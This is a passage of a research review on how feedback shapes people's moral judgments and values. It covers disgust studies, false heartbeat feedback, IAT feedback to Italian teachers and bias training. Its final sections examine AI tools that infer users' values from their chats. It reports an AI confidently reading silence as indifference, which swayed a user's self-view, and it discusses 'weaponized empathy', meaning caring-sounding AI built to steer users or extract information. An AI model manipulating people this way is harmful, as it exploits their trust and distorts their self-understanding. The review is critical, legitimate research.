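Researchers have also tried to separate feelings from values by making people feel disgusted before they judge someone else's conduct. Disgust is useful for this because it can arise when nobody has done anything wrong. Anger usually involves the belief that someone has misbehaved, so it is hard to tell whether the feeling or the belief affects the judgment. If a foul smell makes people condemn a thief more harshly, a feeling alone has influenced a moral judgment.

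*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) distinguishes this "amplification" hypothesis from two others. The weaker "elicitation" hypothesis is that wrongdoing disgusts people, and the much stronger "moralization" hypothesis is that disgust can make a harmless act seem wrong.

Cameron, Payne and Doris suggested in *Morality in High Definition* (2013) that people can protect themselves from amplification by telling their emotions apart. Some people describe nearly every unpleasant experience as feeling "bad", while others distinguish disgust from anger, sadness and fear. Disgusting pictures made moral judgments harsher only among people who were poor at making these distinctions. In a second study, encouraging participants to distinguish their emotions weakened the influence of disgust. Schwarz and Clore's theory would predict this, since someone who thinks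 "that picture was revolting" has identified the source of her feeling, while someone who merely feels bad could mistake it for disapproval of the thief. The findings also suggest that people might learn a general skill for correcting such mistakes, without needing evidence about each judgment.

But there may be very little to correct here either. Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished experiments and found that incidental disgust made moral judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect that small, the average disgusted person is harsher than about 54 percent of people who aren't disgusted, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The effect was largest when experimenters used tastes or smells to induce disgust. Studies that found no effect seemed less likely to have been published, and adjusting for this lowered the estimate to −0.01. Landy and Goodwin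 also regard 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had flaws that could have inflated it.

Disgust could still affect some people even if its average effect is near zero. If it made a tenth of people harsher by half a standard deviation and did nothing to anyone else, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations. Cameron and colleagues may have found such a group, but their evidence is an interaction in two studies, which needs replication when the main effect is this uncertain.

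Moral judgment is more strongly related to people's general tendency to feel disgust. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of .23 between how easily people are disgusted and how harshly they judge. This doesn't show that disgust causes the harshness. As Landy and Goodwin point out, people often come across disgusting things because someone has broken a rule, for example by not cleaning up after a dog. People who judge harshly may notice such offences more and so feel disgusted more often.

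Even if disgust is the cause, much of it may be integral, a response to the act itself. An easily disgusted person may condemn an act because it revolts her, and she may think that revulsion is reason enough. The experiments on incidental disgust can't show whether she would accept that reason, because almost nobody thinks that a smell in the laboratory should determine how wrong an act is.

### Reports that create a feeling

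In a 1966 experiment, the psychologist Stuart Valins used false heart-rate feedback to give people evidence of a reaction they hadn't had. Male students looked at ten photographs of semi-nude women while listening to a recording that they believed was their own heartbeat. Its pace changed during five of the photographs. The students rated those five as more attractive than the others and were more likely to choose them when Valins offered photographs to take home. A control group that heard the same sounds but knew they weren't heartbeats showed no such preference. Several weeks later, in an interview seemingly unrelated to the experiment, the students still preferred the photographs that had supposedly excited them.

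Self-perception theory, which can also explain why people accept altered survey answers, can explain the initial ratings. A man who hears what he thinks is his heart speeding up has some reason to think he likes what he sees. But he may also look for whatever excited him and find something he likes. In 1971, John Barefoot and Ronald Straub found that the false heartbeat had no effect on students who had little time to look at the photographs, which suggests that this search matters. The search could also explain why, in later work by Valins, participants kept their preferences even after learning that the heartbeats were fake, since by then they would have found their own reasons for liking the photographs.

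Devices that track emotions now give people similar reports outside the laboratory. Many measure electrodermal activity, small changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, which depend on sweat. The signal rises when a person is aroused, but it doesn't show whether she is enjoying herself. *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018) reports an experiment that used this ambiguity. The researchers showed 64 people feedback from their own skin. They told some that the signal measured how "alert and engaged" they were, told others that it measured how "stressed" they were, and gave the rest no description. These descriptions significantly influenced how participants thought they felt.

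Many participants described testing the system, but they deferred to it anyway. Some overrode their own judgment because they thought the system had information about their emotions that they lacked. This belief may be common. In a separate survey of 188 people, Hollis and colleagues found strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion, and many respondents expected the measurement to be objective.

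The skin data were real, unlike Valins's heartbeats, and only the description varied. This makes the error harder to detect. Suppose the Italian teacher wears such a device and it registers arousal when new pupils from abroad join her class. If the screen shows "stressed", she may search for what is bothering her and conclude that she is uneasy with them. If it shows "alert and engaged", she may conclude that she enjoys teaching them. Her later statements would seem to confirm the device's description, as with an altered survey answer.

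People can also benefit from false feedback. *EmotionCheck* (Costa et al., 2016) tested a wearable device that gave people a false impression of a slow heart rate. In an experiment with 67 participants, the false feedback kept anxiety lower than in a control group. Someone who wants to be calm might well approve of this influence, and even choose to wear the device. It is less clear that it would still work once she knew the heartbeat was false.

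Explaining how a device works does not reliably make people judge it better. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied how people responded when an algorithm that estimated their mood also showed its workings. People who already had a theory of how it worked tended to fixate on its flaws and lose confidence in it, while the explanation helped people who had no theory. But confidence is useful only if the estimate is right, because someone who trusts a wrong estimate more after an explanation is more likely to believe she had a feeling she didn't have.

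## Changes in conduct after bias feedback

Most of the experiments described so far measured what people said about themselves. A few measured what people did afterwards, and these provide the best evidence of correction, in which people change their conduct to fit values they already held. Whatever the Italian teacher thinks of her IAT result, researchers can compare the grades she gives at the end of the semester with those given by teachers who didn't know their results.

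### Grades in Italian schools

Alesina and colleagues first checked whether teachers' grades were biased against immigrant pupils. Italian pupils take a national test at the end of middle school, and its markers don't know whose answers they are reading. Among pupils with the same test score, teachers gave immigrants about 0.10 points less than natives, on a scale that runs from 3 to 10, with 6 as the pass grade. The gap was 0.18 points among high-scoring pupils and 0.06 among low-scoring ones. Teachers give most immigrant pupils exactly a 6, which leaves little room for bias to show at the lower end.

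The gap could have causes other than bias, since teachers also grade oral work and behaviour, which the national test doesn't cover. If bias caused it, teachers with more negative IAT scores should have had larger gaps. They did, but in the main analysis the relationship was too weak to be statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers adjusted for the small number of pupils per teacher.

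The field experiment took place in the 2016/17 school year and included 533 mathematics and literature teachers in 65 schools in northern Italy. The teachers took two IATs, one with boys' names and one with girls'. More than 80 percent accepted an offer to learn their results, and those with worse scores were no less likely to accept. In a random half of the schools, teachers got their results by email just before they decided their students' January grades. The others got theirs within two weeks after grading.

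The email gave each teacher her two scores and said whether they suggested a slight, moderate or strong association. It explained that the test reveals attitudes, not behaviour, and that attitudes may come from the surrounding culture. It didn't mention grades or recommend any action.

In the schools where the results came after grading, native pupils averaged 7.03 and immigrant pupils 6.37. In the schools where the results came before grading, immigrants' grades were 0.20 points higher and natives' were 0.15 points lower, narrowing the gap by 0.35 points (95 percent interval 0.13 to 0.57), or about half. About 22 percent of immigrant grades in the comparison schools were fails, and early feedback lowered this by roughly 6 percentage points.

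Teachers usually reach the January grade by averaging a pupil's earlier marks and then rounding up or down, so they probably made most of these changes by rounding differently. If one immigrant pupil in five got an extra point, their average would rise by 0.20. Alesina and colleagues took the grades from official records, and the teachers did not know the researchers could see them, so the teachers probably weren't trying to please the researchers.

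### General advice and personal results

Reading any message about immigrants and bias might have had the same effect as a personal score. Alesina and colleagues tested this online in early 2021 with other middle school teachers. After taking an IAT, the teachers guessed how biased their result would be. One group was then told that everyone has biases, that these can harm pupils, and that recognising them can reduce their influence on things like grades. The other group was told the same thing and also shown their own result.

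About three weeks later, 146 teachers each graded ten short answers. The researchers had randomly put immigrant names on four of the answers and native names on the other six. This made unfairness much easier to detect than in real schools, because a teacher who ignores the names should, on average, give both groups the same grades for answers of the same quality.

On average, adding the personal result made no difference to the gap between the two groups of names. But this average concealed opposite effects on different teachers. If D is the teacher's IAT score, the researchers' statistical model gives the following estimates for how much higher she graded immigrant names than native ones:

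general advice only: 0.42 − 0.43 × D

general advice and own result: −0.16 + 0.42 × D

| Teacher's D score | General advice only | Advice and own result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no association) | +0.42 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | +0.21 | +0.05 |
| 0.7 (the average) | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| 1.0 | −0.01 | +0.26 |

Learning the result raised immigrants' grades relative to natives' among teachers with high scores and lowered them among teachers with low scores. The effect changed direction at a score of about 0.68, close to the average teacher's 0.70, which is why the overall effect was almost zero. Apparently the result could reassure teachers as well as warn them. A teacher told only that everyone is biased may raise immigrants' grades a little to be safe, but she has no reason to if she learns that she shows no bias.

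Alesina and colleagues conclude that strongly biased teachers ignored the general advice and responded only to their own result. These teachers probably didn't think the advice applied to them. Eighty percent of the teachers had expected a less biased result than they got, and they accounted for the effect of personal feedback. Someone who believes she is fairer than most can agree with a message about bias and assume that her colleagues need it, which is harder to do with her own score. Disputants in the negotiation studies ignored a warning about self-serving bias in much the same way.

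However, teachers with worse results were also more likely to be surprised by them. Of those with a moderate or strong association, 94 percent had underestimated it. When the researchers included both severity and surprise in the same model, neither had a clear effect of its own, so teachers may have responded to the bad result itself, whether or not they expected it.

It is also uncertain whether biased teachers ignored the general advice, because every teacher received some message. Alesina and colleagues wanted a third group that received no message, but couldn't recruit enough teachers during the pandemic. Teachers with high scores who got only general advice graded the two sets of names about equally. They may have graded this way all along, or they may have been harsher on immigrants before the advice and corrected for it.

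### Correcting too much

Fair grading in the online experiment would have produced no gap in grades, because the names had nothing to do with the answers. By that standard, showing the most biased teachers their personal results did not make them fairer than general advice did. A teacher who scored 1.0 graded almost evenly after general advice, but favoured immigrant names by about a quarter of a point after seeing her own result. Estimates this far from the average are rough, but they suggest that some teachers added points to make up for a bias that wasn't affecting their grades.

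Alesina and colleagues had raised this worry in the 2018 version of their paper. They reported that mathematics teachers with stronger stereotypes gave immigrants lower grades than natives with the same test results, while literature teachers' grades did not depend on their stereotypes. Yet all the teachers who learned their results in time raised immigrants' grades, so feedback might cause a reaction in "individuals who were not acting in a biased way". In the 2024 version, they repeat the concern and call for more research.

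The field experiment can't show directly how many teachers overcorrected. Pupils take no national test in January, so bias can't be separated from real differences in work in the grade gap between natives and immigrants. A rough comparison suggests that teachers may have corrected about twice as much as they needed to. Alesina and colleagues converted the effect of the feedback into end-of-year grades, which teachers award more leniently, and got 0.23 points. In earlier years, the gap between natives and immigrants with equal test scores was only 0.10 points. However, the interval around 0.23 runs from 0.09 to 0.36, so it includes an exact correction.

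An IAT score is a poor guide to how much a teacher should correct her grades, because it measures sorting speed, not grading. It is also noisy: the teachers took their two tests one after the other, yet the scores correlated at only .28, and about a quarter of the teachers got one result that counted as biased and one that didn't. To add the right number of points, a teacher would have to know how many she had been taking away. Covering the names before marking removes their influence, whatever its size. Feedback may therefore work better when it leads teachers to mark anonymously than when it leads them to add points.

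Native pupils' grades also fell. Alesina and colleagues suggest this happened because teachers grade pupils relative to the rest of the class and because the feedback compared the two groups. A lower grade was a fair correction only if the pupil had previously been graded too generously; otherwise it was a new unfairness.

### Which teachers responded

Before getting any feedback, teachers in the field experiment said whether they agreed that employers should give Italians priority over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Their answers express an explicit attitude, but probably also reflect how much they value equality. About 59 percent of the teachers favoured equal access to jobs. Early feedback narrowed the gap in grades by about 0.53 points among these teachers and had no effect among the rest.

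Alesina and colleagues suggest that the egalitarian teachers responded more because they had been less aware of their bias and so learned more from the result. It is just as plausible that they responded because they disapproved of the bias. A teacher who thinks Italians should come first can learn that she associates Italian names with good qualities and see nothing to correct. The two explanations could both be true, since an egalitarian who doesn't know about her bias has something to learn and a reason to act on it. The teachers who favoured equal access had slightly less negative IAT scores on average, so harsher feedback doesn't explain their stronger response.

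The researchers didn't randomly assign teachers their views on jobs, so something else about the egalitarian teachers could have made them more responsive. Still, the pattern matches results from Grube and from Hahn and Gawronski, in which the evidence affected only people who already had a standard it conflicted with.

The field experiment can't show whether the feedback changed anyone's values or attitudes, because teachers answered the question about jobs only once. In the online experiment, they answered it before the feedback and after grading, but the article reports no effect of feedback on the second answer. Neither experiment included a questionnaire about values. The field comparison also ended within weeks, when the remaining teachers received their results, so we don't know whether the fairer grades, or the more generous ones, lasted until June.

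### Publicity about a whole profession

People sometimes correct a bias without learning anything about themselves individually. Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found racial bias among professional basketball referees in the United States. Alesina and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Devin Pope, Price and Wolfers, which found that the bias disappeared after the media drew attention to the earlier finding.

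The referees learned about bias in their profession, as the Italian teachers did from the general advice. But they also learned from media coverage that other people were checking their decisions. A referee who cares only about his reputation would then have a reason to change, as would one who is ashamed of having been unfair, so a change in conduct doesn't show which value he was acting on. The Italian experiment is better evidence because the teachers' results were confidential and they had no reason to think anyone was checking the grades they gave.

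### The prejudice habit-breaking programme

Psychologist Patricia Devine compares implicit bias to a bad habit. People pick it up from their surroundings, it operates unintentionally, and they can break it if they know about it, care about its effects and practise alternatives. In *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias* (2012), Devine, Forscher and colleagues tested a programme based on this idea with 91 non-Black psychology students at an American university.

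All the students took a race IAT and learned their results. The 38 in the control group then went home. The other 53 watched a 45-minute interactive slideshow, which explained how implicit bias can lead to discrimination in medicine, hiring and everyday encounters. It then taught five strategies:

1. Notice when a response is based on a stereotype, ask why it occurred, and replace it.
2. Imagine people who contradict the stereotype.
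3. Find out specific things about a person instead of relying on her group.
4. Imagine a situation from her point of view.
5. Look for chances to meet and get to know people from the group.

Over the next eight weeks, the average IAT score fell from 0.47 to 0.30 in the programme group and went from 0.42 to 0.47 in the control group. Students in the programme also became more concerned about discrimination as a social problem.

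Devine and colleagues measured awareness of bias separately from values. They asked students how they *should* react in certain situations, such as whether they should feel uncomfortable sitting next to a Black person on a bus, and then how they *would* react. A student who became more aware of her bias would give more biased answers to the second question, but she would change her answers to the first only if she revised her standards. After the programme, students said they would react with somewhat more bias than they had previously thought, but their views of how they should react stayed the same. The programme also did not change their stated attitudes towards Black people or their "internal motivation" to avoid prejudice, which comes from personal values rather than fear of disapproval.

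In the terms used here, the students acknowledged more bias without revising their values. This may simply be because most of them already endorsed these standards. Their internal motivation started at about 7.6 on a scale that ends at 9, so it had only a little room to rise.

Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the prejudice habit*, repeated the experiment with 292 students. They gave the IAT and the questionnaires every other day for two weeks and invited the students back two years later. The table compares the programme's effects in the two studies, relative to control groups that received only their IAT results.

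| Outcome | Devine and colleagues | Forscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IAT score | Lower for eight weeks | No difference, as both groups improved |
| Awareness of one's own bias | Higher | Higher at first, then back to where it began |
| Concern about discrimination | Higher | Higher |
| Standards for one's own conduct | No change | No change |
| Value-based motivation to avoid prejudice | No change | No change two years later |
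| Conduct | Not measured | More public objections to stereotyping two years later |

In the larger study, IAT scores fell by about 0.011 a day in both groups, or roughly 0.15 over the two weeks. The students took the test up to eight times, so practice may explain the fall. Forscher and colleagues point out that practice may also have hidden a real effect of the programme. But *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, a review of ways to reduce bias, reports that nobody has reproduced the original eight-week reduction. It also describes a test of nine other interventions, which all reduced implicit preferences immediately but lost their effect within hours or days.

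The increase in concern seems more reliable, although it was small. After two weeks, the groups in the larger study differed by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. A later overview of the programme, *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work*, reports that two larger trials replicated the effects on both concern and awareness. This overstates Forscher and colleagues' results on awareness, which rose for about a week and then faded.

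The strategies themselves may not have mattered much. Students in the larger study reported using them about nine times in two weeks on average, but for each strategy the most common answer was that they hadn't used it at all. Students who used the strategies more did not generally differ from the others in bias, concern or awareness. But when students wrote about their everyday thoughts and conversations, those who had taken the programme were more likely than the control group to mention other people acting with bias and to call some instance of bias wrong. Forscher and colleagues think this could sustain itself, because noticing more bias makes people more concerned, which leads them to notice more.

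Feedback alone changed the grades Italian teachers gave, but American students who got only feedback became no more concerned about discrimination and no more aware of their own bias. The difference may lie in what each group had to do next. The teachers had to decide grades within days and had a clear way to apply what they had learned. The students went home, and the researchers later asked them about discrimination in society, on which their own IAT scores had little bearing. If the researchers had asked them to mark essays, the students' grading might have changed even though their answers did not.

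### An objection posted two years later

To test whether the programme affected conduct, Forscher and colleagues invited the students to a seemingly unrelated survey about a new section of the campus newspaper. The students read an essay, supposedly by another student, which argued that racial stereotypes are useful and that people object to them only out of political correctness. They could post a comment, rate privately how far they agreed, and donate some of their $10 payment to charity.

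Of the 29 programme students who commented, 79 percent disagreed with the essay, compared with 48 percent of the 50 control students. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they disagreed in private. They also gave almost the same amount to a charity that works against racial discrimination, $1.10 and $1.06.

Perhaps the programme made students more willing to say in public what both groups believed. That would be useful, and the effect would have lasted unusually long for a slideshow. But this was the only clear difference among several outcomes, and the group was small because only 37 percent of the original students agreed to take part again and not all of them finished. Even if the effect is real, the students were correcting someone else, and neither study measured whether they treated Black people more fairly themselves.

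### Guilt and hypocrisy

Devine's theory treats values as an important cause of correction, not as something that changes. Devine and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who opposed prejudice felt guilty when they believed they had acted with bias. These people then looked for information that would help them do better and put more effort into tasks they thought would reduce their bias.

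A technique called hypocrisy induction produces this kind of discomfort deliberately. Experimenters ask people to affirm a value, for example by writing about why everyone deserves fair treatment, and then to recall times they failed to live up to it. The order matters because, after explaining why fairness is important, the teacher would find it awkward to decide that it isn't. She also can't undo what she did last term, so the easiest way for her to feel consistent again is to act more fairly from now on.

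This makes hypocrisy induction a promising way to change conduct, but a poor test of whether evidence about motives changes values, because the first step commits people to the value. Rokeach's students did not go through such a step, so they could resolve the inconsistency by changing how they ranked their values.

### Caution in conversation

Fear of being biased may also make people's interactions with other ethnic groups worse. *Completing the Implicit Association Test Reduces Positive Intergroup Interaction Behavior* reports two experiments in which some White participants took a race IAT before talking with someone from another ethnic group. Their partners felt less positively regarded than the partners of White participants who hadn't taken the test.

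Neither an IAT unrelated to race nor a questionnaire about prejudice had this effect, so being tested or thinking about prejudice was not enough to cause it. The effect also did not occur when the partner was White. The second experiment suggested that participants who had taken the race IAT were more cautious and revealed less about themselves. A partner may mistake someone's care not to offend for not wanting to be there.

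In these experiments, taking the test caused the effect, rather than being told the result. People can feel themselves slowing down on half the trials, so the test may have given participants some evidence of bias before anyone told them a score. Learning their score might make them even more cautious, or it might reassure those who had feared worse.

If this is correction, it went wrong, because the participants presumably valued treating their partners well. The reason may be that effort shows in a conversation, whereas a teacher can change a grade without the pupil seeing her hesitate. Forscher and colleagues mention a related danger, that people who worry about acting with bias may avoid members of minority groups altogether. The habit-breaking programme is meant to prevent this by giving people something constructive to do, including seeking out more contact. An Italian teacher who receives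 only an email with her result might grade immigrant pupils more fairly but also become stiffer with them in class, and a study that measured only grades would count this as a success.

### From correction to a new value

To correct her grading, the teacher needs to believe that the association might be affecting it, think that it shouldn't, and have some way to prevent it. The feedback gives her reason to believe the first, and the second follows from values she already holds. She can therefore cover the names on the essays without caring more about fairness than she did last year. This is why answers to the jobs question predicted who would respond, and why the American students could expect more bias from themselves while keeping the same standards.

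Forscher and colleagues explain the stability of the students' values with Rokeach's theory of the self. On this theory, values are central to how a person sees herself, so changing one means changing much else, while beliefs about discrimination are easier to change. Yet Rokeach himself reported lasting changes in how students ranked equality after a single session. The measures may explain part of the difference. Rokeach's students had to rank equality against other values, whereas a student who already strongly agrees that prejudice is wrong can give the same answer even if she now ranks equality above ambition.

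Correcting her bias could still lead the teacher to revise her values later, for example if she discovers a conflict between them only when she tries to be fair. Suppose she has always believed that equal work deserves equal grades and that a good teacher helps pupils who have had a harder start. These values rarely seemed to clash while she thought her grades were unbiased. Now she has to decide whether to stop at removing her bias or to give immigrant pupils extra help, perhaps at the expense of native pupils. Either choice may lead her to rank one of these values above the other for the first time.

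The teacher might also infer her values from her own conduct, as self-perception theory would predict. After a year of covering names and explaining to colleagues why she does it, she might conclude that fairness has always mattered to her more than she realised (adoption), or that it has come to matter more (value revision). But if correcting herself is tiring or makes her awkward with her pupils, she may instead decide that a slight preference for familiar names is nothing to be ashamed of.

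None of these experiments could have detected a change in the values people endorse, because such a change would probably take months and none of the experiments asked people to rank their values. A study would have to follow teachers for a whole school year and check whether those whose grading changed most were also the ones whose values changed.

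## What people do with an AI's account of their values

A teacher's messages to colleagues, friends and relatives over a school year record much of what she argues for, worries about and spends her time on. Few people reread their messages to learn about their values, but an AI language model can read them and produce a value profile. The profile is based on what she wrote when nobody was asking about her values, and she can check it against the original messages, which she can't do with an IAT score.

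Such a profile still doesn't measure endorsed values, because people also write things out of habit, politeness or the needs of a job. A teacher whose messages to parents are full of rules and deadlines may think kindness should come first. If her profile puts conformity at the top, she has to decide whether the ranking reflects a hidden motive, her job or an error.

### From messages to a profile

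Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, describe a web application that builds a separate profile for each of a user's relationships. It works as follows:

1. The user exports chat logs from services such as WhatsApp, Slack or Discord. Each log covers one relationship, with a person or a group.
2. The software replaces names with labels and starts a new conversation wherever more than two hours pass between messages.
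3. A language model reads each conversation and rates the user on Schwartz's ten basic values, from 1 (rejects the value or acts against it) to 5 (strongly expresses it). If the conversation contains no evidence about a value, the model marks "no data".
4. The model also rates, from 0 to 100, how much the conversation reveals about the user's values (*I*) and how strong the evidence is for each value (*C*).
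5. The software averages the ratings for each value within each relationship, giving more weight to revealing conversations and well-supported ratings.
6. The user sees the profiles and can click through to the conversations behind them and the model's one-sentence reasons.

The weight of each rating in step 5 is

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × *I* ÷ 100) × *C* ÷ 100

Suppose the teacher has three conversations with her sister. In a long one about their father's illness, the model rates her benevolence at 5, with *I* = 80 and *C* = 90, for a weight of 0.76. In a brief one about train times, it rates her benevolence at 2, with *I* = 10 and *C* = 50, for a weight of 0.14. It marks the third "no data", so that conversation is left out of the average. Her benevolence towards her sister is then (5 × 0.76 + 2 × 0.14) ÷ (0.76 + 0.14) = 4.5, whereas a plain average would be 3.5.

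Koo and colleagues chose the 0.8 in this formula because pilot participants found that it gave profiles closer to their own understanding of each relationship. This suits a tool that users are supposed to recognise themselves in. But it also pulls the profiles towards what users already believe, which is a drawback if the aim is to show them something they have missed.

The "no data" mark matters because, in the pilot, models without this option gave low ratings to values that had not come up. Some values seldom come up. The model found evidence about tradition in only 18 percent of conversations, and about universalism (concern for all people and for nature) in 21 percent.

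### How accurate the profiles were

Eighteen people, mostly students, uploaded 79 chat logs containing almost 5,900 conversations. Koo and colleagues first tested whether the profiles differed between relationships. They built each profile from 70 percent of the conversations, then had a program match other conversations to relationships using only the value ratings. The program chose the right relationship 36.8 percent of the time, compared with 23.0 percent by chance.

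This shows that the ratings vary systematically between relationships, but not that they describe anyone's values correctly. One participant belonged to a group that tries to finish video games as fast as possible, and his profile there was high in achievement, which he pointed out was what the group talked about. The topic alone could have identified many of the conversations.

The other test compared the system's ratings with participants' own views. Before seeing their profiles, participants said how far they agreed with up to ten statements such as "I show more achievement toward my adviser than toward my friends". Excluding neutral answers, their responses matched the system's direction of difference 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The statements covered the largest differences the system had found for each person, so agreement about smaller ones would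 probably be lower.

An outsider might also have done well on this test, since anyone who knows that one chat is with an adviser and the other with friends could guess in which one achievement comes up more. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, people have self-knowledge only if they predict better than an outsider. That standard applies here to both the participants and the software, but the study did not include any outsiders.

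Koo and colleagues had only the users themselves check the model's ratings, because asking other people would have exposed private conversations to strangers who lacked the context to interpret them. This is reasonable, but when a user disagrees with the model, she may have either learned something about herself or found an error, and we can't tell from the 71.2 percent figure which is more common. Her agreement doesn't show that a rating is correct either, since people also accept their own survey answers after experimenters have secretly reversed them.

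### What users accepted, disputed and reconsidered

In interviews, participants accepted many of the broad differences the AI found between their values in different relationships. One had uploaded chats from a group project he led and another in which he was an ordinary member. The chats from the project he led scored higher on power and lower on benevolence, and he thought this reflected what each role had required of him. Another participant said his low score for self-direction with a friend reflected how supportive he was in that friendship.

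Participants disputed particular readings more often than whole profiles. The model had interpreted one man's effort to finish a task as concern for his group's welfare, but he said he "just wanted to get things done". Another man rejected a low rating for universalism in his chats with his mother because the model had taken a joke literally. Religious language that seemed threatening in a third participant's chat came from an inside joke about *The Exorcist*. Koo and colleagues used a fairly small model so that they could keep the messages on their own servers, and they expect larger ones to handle such nuances better. Larger models would still miss the important conversations that several people said they had by phone or in person.

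Some participants reconsidered their answers. One woman was surprised by her high score for self-direction with her boss, until she reread the messages and noticed how much freedom he gave her. A man found that some of his results were the opposite of his questionnaire answers. After reading the conversations and the model's reasons, he said he couldn't dispute the logic and hadn't been thinking of all those conversations when he answered.

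He had good grounds to change his mind, because the messages were evidence that he had forgotten. But he changed his account of how he behaves with certain people, not his view of what should guide him. One participant explicitly distinguished between the two, telling the interviewers that he valued achievement "way more" than his chats showed. Koo and colleagues also make this distinction, and say that no profile is a more authentic account of a person than another.

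One woman also considered correcting her behavior. She connected a low score for self-direction to her repeated apologies, and said she might check her next message to her parents for another apology. The study ended with the interview, so we don't know whether she did.

Value labels can also mislead anyone trying to detect value revision from what people say about their profiles. One participant said that he and a close friend would get on better if they were "less benevolent towards each other". The two of them showed affection by teasing, and he took the rise in benevolence to mean that they had become more formal. Without that context, he would seem to be giving up on kindness.

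### Choosing between a questionnaire and an AI's profile

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested whether people would recognise themselves better in an AI's profile of them than in their own questionnaire answers. Twenty people, with an average age of 23, chatted for about a month with "Day", an AI companion that the researchers had instructed to talk like a good friend. The instructions did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, on topics ranging from rodeos to exam stress.

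Participants also filled in a 57-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. A language model then answered the same questionnaire on each person's behalf, using only the chats. On the six-point scale, it matched the person's answer exactly 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point 63.6 percent of the time. By comparison, random answers would come within one point 44 percent of the time if people's own answers were spread evenly over the scale.

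Participants then compared two charts of their values, without knowing which came from the questionnaire and which from the AI. Fifteen thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better, and five preferred the AI's. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time, so people tended to recognise their own answers.

Some of the five had good reasons to distrust their questionnaires. One realised that she had misread several questions. Another said that Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle, and that she might be more opinionated if she took it again. A third noticed that the AI had done well on the questions he found most ambiguous. They could have preferred the AI's chart without having changed any of their values. Like Rokeach's students who ranked their values carelessly, they may have found a better answer than their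 first one.

### When silence looks like indifference

One of the fifteen who preferred the questionnaire's chart was a PhD student who had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI had given the same item a 2, explaining in the first person, as though he were speaking, that this was "not really something I think about". He and Day had never discussed the subject, but when he read the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

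Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. The AI had inferred that he did not value something because the topic was absent, and its fluent explanation led him to doubt his own answer. Its description of his attention may well have been accurate. But people seldom think about things they value and already have, such as clean water, so how often he thinks about national security is a poor guide to how much it matters to him.

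A simple calculation shows how little the silence was worth. Suppose that in a month of casual chat, one in ten people who care about national security would mention it, and one in fifty of those who don't. If the chance that someone cares was 50 percent to begin with, his silence lowers it to

(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.48

or 48 percent. This student had also sent Day only 70 messages, the fewest of anyone in the study. *Value Faces* would have had a way to record the gap as "no data", but here the model produced an answer to all 57 items.

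The AI's ratings agreed only weakly with participants' own ratings on items about the security of society. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.08 for these items, compared with 0.41 for achievement. One participant was impressed when the AI matched his rating of 5 for national security by drawing on his interest in strategy games, AI risk and law school. Given the weak agreement across the group, that match could easily have been luck.

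The PhD student also thought the AI had picked up something true about his career. He said that a wish to be rich, which he had tried to talk himself out of, "kind of leaks through in my chat". That could be a real hidden motive. But he accepted this claim, which was based on things he had written, as well as one that was based on nothing, so we can't tell from his reaction whether a claim had evidence behind it.

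Other participants were harder to persuade. One man had said he didn't want power over other people, but the AI rated him as wanting it because he enjoyed provoking the chatbot. He thought it had captured his style but exaggerated his desire for power. Another man had rated being wealthy as important, and laughed when the AI cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't value wealth. A woman had rated caring for nature at 5, but the AI gave her a 2. She accepted that she wasn't doing much for nature but decided that she did care a lot about it, and recognising a gap like this is often the first step towards changing one's conduct.

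Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, report that some participants revised their view of themselves "on the spot" after reading the AI's reasons, and that several noticed themselves doing it. But participants did not fill in the questionnaire again, so these revisions may not have lasted beyond the interview.

### The warning about "weaponized empathy"

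By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, and 17 worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values. Yun and colleagues share this worry. They call a design "weaponized empathy" when the AI system sounds caring and understanding but its developers have optimised its responses to steer people or get information out of them.

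They argue that a system can reflect someone's values accurately and still work against her interests. People can often guess what another person wants from them, such as money or approval, and they watch for signs of deceit. People can't do this with a chatbot, whose objectives come from its training. It also has no reputation or feelings at stake if it betrays them. Its explanations don't solve the problem, because a user can't tell whether an explanation serves her or someone else.

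An account of someone's values could do harm in two ways. Suppose a company that sells training courses offers our teacher a free profile. If the profile correctly shows that she cares about being good at her job, the company can appeal to that when it pitches its courses. The company could also tell her, falsely, that ambition matters more to her than she admits. She might then come to see herself as ambitious and buy a course for that reason.

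Yun and colleagues did not test either possibility. Day had no hidden purpose, and the warning came partly from worst-case scenarios discussed in interviews. However, the PhD student doubted his own answer even though nobody was trying to mislead him, so someone who was trying could plausibly make people doubt their answers more often.

### Curiosity and discomfort

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, found that people shown what an AI could infer about them were more curious than distressed. They built the "Reflective Layer", a tool that extracts facts from a person's ChatGPT history and draws conclusions the person never stated. These conclusions are broader than values, covering identity, traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 conclusions in total, about 12 each. Each user picked half of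 their own set, and the tool picked the other half as especially sensitive.

Afterwards, participants' ratings averaged 4.33 out of 5 for how interested they felt and 1.67 for how upset. Their comfort with the conclusions averaged about 4 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. One participant compared the tool to a journal that showed him things he wouldn't have noticed in his chat logs.

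Discomfort had several causes:

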